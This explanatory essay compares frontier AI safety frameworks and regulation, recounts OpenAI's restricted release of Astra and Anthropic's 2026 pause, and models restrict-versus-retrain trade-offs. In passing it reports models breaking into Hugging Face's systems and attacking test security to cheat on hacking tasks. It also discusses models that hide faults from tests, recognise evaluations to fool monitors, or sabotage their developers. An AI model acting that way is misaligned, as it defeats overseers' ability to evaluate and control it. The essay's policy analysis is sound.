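The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. The research organisation GovAI is more favourable in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Both points are fair. A promise that Anthropic would have broken under pressure was worth little, but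 critics have lost a definite step that they could hold the company to.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at the High threshold, and during development as well for one at the Critical threshold. OpenAI's overlapping *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, defines severe harm as including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold because it could not rule that out. But OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains.

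xAI's framework has become less definite. The older version that METR quotes had two numerical conditions for release. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The second condition was lax, since a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed, but outsiders could check it. The framework that xAI (2026) adopted in June requires "acceptable" risk and gives no such numbers.

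California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. This makes their promises enforceable, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. A company that promises only to keep risk acceptable can nearly always argue that it complied, which it could not easily do after exceeding a written 5% limit.

### The European Union's powers

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a similar weakness. METR notes that signatories agree to proceed only if they find a model's systemic risks acceptable, but they define the risk tiers themselves.

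Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can overrule the developer of a general-purpose model. It can require the developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, or to withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first hold talks with the developer, and can make any commitments the developer offers in those talks binding.

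These enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026. A developer that ignores such a demand risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

The Commission can therefore choose from much the same responses as a developer. Its powers cover only the EU market, so a developer could comply by blocking access there and changing nothing elsewhere. These powers also have little effect on open weights that people have already downloaded.

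### How OpenAI handled Astra

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI delayed, retrained and restricted the same model. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which it was preparing for release. Its models had also recently broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

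After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark in which models build attacks from known software flaws. It might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI made a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

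By then OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse more. On the company's jailbreak tests for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set hard hacking tasks that a model could cheat on by attacking the security systems around the test. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI had modelled these tests on the Hugging Face incident, and a developer can easily train a model to pass particular tests, so the results are weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in unfamiliar situations.

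OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop a task. It limited advanced security work to a small group of testers, with approved defenders to get access later. It released the model widely on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), 27 days after its first warning. When the model reached the highest threshold, OpenAI briefly delayed and restricted its release rather than withholding it.

That outcome was consistent with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because the company judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. However, OpenAI was judging its own model under rules it was already rewriting, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported in August. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement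 learning run. This would bring the decision forward from release to training.

The safeguards had drawbacks. OpenAI estimated that its internal monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities. OpenAI warned that its monitors might interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

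### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

Anthropic went further with some of its models. In an essay published on 30 November, Amodei disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, and had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

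The six-week delay applies to pretraining, as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports. Amodei wanted the time mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the delay, and he was prepared to extend it. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him on the first two decisions but describes the six weeks as a delay to a release.

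Anthropic paused releases because its safeguards failed an evaluation. Amodei wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Outsiders can't easily judge from Anthropic's policy how far short they fell. The company promises there that its classifiers for biological and chemical weapons will be at least as robust as its first ones, but that doesn't establish what a more capable model needs. Anthropic therefore decides alone when the classifiers are good enough to resume releases.

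The pause covered general release, so Anthropic could still give vetted users access and keep selling the models it had already released. The pause was therefore much less drastic than taking a product away from customers.

The limit on internal use dealt with a danger that remains when a developer withholds a model from the public but lets it work freely on the company's own code. Anthropic warns in its policy that, in the near term, a misaligned model has the best opportunity for serious sabotage inside an AI company, where it could affect how the company trains the model's successors and tests their safety.

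Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading can't show that investors approved of the delay, but it suggests they did not see it as a disaster. Amodei presented the company's voluntary steps as an example for the industry. He argued that six weeks is substantial when the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

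The criticism Nolan describes came before the essay and concerned Anthropic's wider conduct. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and some accused it of pushing the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

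Pausing public releases does little to answer those critics, who worry about what Anthropic does with its models internally. Two other steps address their concern more directly. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make future models more capable. But Amodei suggested that the law should require perhaps 60 to 90 days for a significantly more powerful model, so the 14-day trial period is short by his own standard.

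### A simple model of the choice

A small calculation shows what the choice depends on. Take a fixed period, such as a year. Let *B* be the benefit of releasing the model without limits and *H* the expected harm. The three responses then have these values:

- Restricting: *sB* − *ℓH* − *c*, where *s* is the share of the benefit that remains, *ℓ* is the leak rate and *c* is the cost of running the restriction.
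- Retraining: (1 − *d*)(*tB* − *rH*) − *C*, where *d* is the share of the period lost to delay, *t* is the share of the benefit that the retrained model keeps, *r* is the share of the harm that remains and *C* is the cost of retraining.
- Withholding: 0.

All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose *B* = 100 and *H* = 400, so that unrestricted release would be worth −300. A restriction keeps 70% of the benefit, leaks 10% of the harm and costs 5. Retraining takes a quarter of the period, keeps 95% of the benefit, leaves 5% of the harm and costs 10. Then

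restricting = 0.7 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 − 5 = 25

retraining = 0.75 × (0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 400) − 10 = 46.25.

Retraining is the best option if it works, but it may teach the model to pass the test while leaving much of the fault in place, which raises *r*.

| Assumptions | Restricting | Retraining | Withholding | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.05, *ℓ* = 0.1 | 25 | 46.25 | 0 | Retraining |
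| *r* = 0.3, *ℓ* = 0.1 | 25 | −28.75 | 0 | Restricting |
| *r* = 0.3, *ℓ* = 0.2 | −15 | −28.75 | 0 | Withholding |

Small changes in the leak rate matter because *H* is large. In this example, restricting is better than withholding only if *ℓ* is below about 16%, and retraining is better than restricting only if *r* is below about 12%. If the developer thinks retraining will either work (*r* = 0.05) or merely hide the fault (*r* = 0.3), it should prefer restricting to retraining when the chance that retraining hides the fault is above about 28%.

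How long retraining takes matters less. If the repair works, retraining is the better choice unless it takes more than about 53% of the period (just over six months of a year). That assumes the benefit arrives evenly, which is wrong for a head start in cybersecurity. If half of the year's benefit fell in the first three months, retraining would be worth 47.5 − 15 − 10 = 22.5, slightly less than restricting.

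The inputs depend on the type of evaluation the model failed. Removing a hacking skill also takes it away from defenders, so *t* might be only 0.5. Retraining would then be worth 12.5, and restricting would be the best option. For a model that deceives its users, admitting fewer customers reduces the harm and the benefit by roughly the same proportion. With *s* and *ℓ* both at 0.7, restricting would be worth −215, while successful retraining would still be worth 46.25.

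### Doing both

A developer can restrict a model while repairing it, then either lift the restriction or keep it as insurance. The next table assumes that the restriction's running cost is spread evenly over the period, and that a restriction blocks the same share of harm from the retrained model as from the original.

| Plan | Repair works (*r* = 0.05) | Repair hides the fault (*r* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
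| Restrict only | 25 | 25 |
| Withhold while retraining, then release fully | 46.25 | −28.75 |
| Restrict while retraining, then release fully | 52.5 | −22.5 |
| Restrict while retraining and afterwards | 40.9 | 33.4 |

Restricting the model during the repair adds 6.25 whether or not the repair works, because the repair takes a quarter of a period and a full period under restriction is worth 25. Keeping the restriction afterwards loses about 12 if the repair worked and gains about 56 if it did not. In this example, keeping the restriction is the better plan if the chance of a hidden fault is above roughly 17%.

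This supports the combination that OpenAI used for Astra, but the calculation relies on the two protections failing independently, and they may not. If a model has learned to recognise tests, the same skill could help it behave well in front of both the trainers and the monitors.

### What an average leaves out

The model counts two harms as equal if their expected values are the same. An expected harm of 400 could come from frequent small frauds, or from a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that does 400,000 in harm. A company can compensate fraud victims and adjust its filters as it learns, but it may not be able to correct its mistake after a pandemic.

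For such harms, a developer may prefer a fixed ceiling on the chance of disaster, whatever the benefits. Suppose the ceiling is 1 in 100,000. A restriction with a 10% leak rate lowers the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. It would still be worth 25 on average, but the remaining risk would be ten times the ceiling, so the developer would have to withhold the model or find a better protection. OpenAI's definition of severe harm (50 deaths or $1 billion) also sets a limit, but on the size of an incident rather than its probability.

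Nobody knows leak rates well enough to be confident in these calculations. The bypass rates in earlier sections come from particular testers, and skilled attackers do better. If the true leak rate could be anywhere from 5% to 30%, the value of restricting ranges from 45 to −55. A developer would then learn more from a better test of its safeguards than from refining its estimate of the benefit.

The value of zero for withholding also depends on what other companies do. If rivals already offer comparable models, part of *H* will happen anyway. Suppose three-quarters of it would. Each developer could then count only 100 of the harm as its own, and restricting would appear to be worth 55. This reasoning is valid for a single company but becomes dangerous when every company uses it, because each treats the others' risk as a reason to add its own. Anthropic therefore takes a sensible precaution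 by requiring extra approval for decisions that rely on this argument, though all the approvers belong to its own governance.

### Whether restriction lets companies avoid repairs

A restricted model still earns money, which weakens the incentive to fix it. The example above counts benefits and harms to everyone. Suppose instead that the company keeps a tenth of the benefit as revenue and pays the costs of restricting or retraining, while other people suffer the harm. Restricting would then earn it 7 − 5 = 2, while retraining would lose it about 3. The company would restrict the model, although retraining is better for society by more than 20. If it feared neither regulators nor lawsuits, it would release the model without limits and earn 10.

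So the objection is right about incentives. It is strongest when the fault has no legitimate use, such as Grok's undressing of people in photographs, which xAI at first left available to paying subscribers on X. It is much weaker for Claude Mythos Preview, because defenders wanted the skill that made the model dangerous.

The companies reply that delay does harm too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", in which advances in AI can give defenders an advantage that may be temporary. Open-weight models are only months behind in hacking, so a defender who waits half a year for a perfect model may get it no earlier than attackers do. This is a good argument for giving defenders early access, but it does not justify selling the same model to everybody else.

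Delay also harms patients. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he began as a biologist hoping to find treatments for major diseases, and moved into AI because he thought it would speed up that work. If a treatment would save 10,000 lives a year, getting it six weeks later would mean about 1,150 more deaths. But clinical trials take years, so a six-week delay to a model may delay the treatment by much less.

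Restricting a model can also impose much of this loss on patients. Because Fable 5's biology filter was broad, the people most likely to use the model to develop treatments gained the least from its early release. They must wait until Anthropic can tell their work apart from a weapon-maker's, which requires a better classifier or approving them as trusted users.
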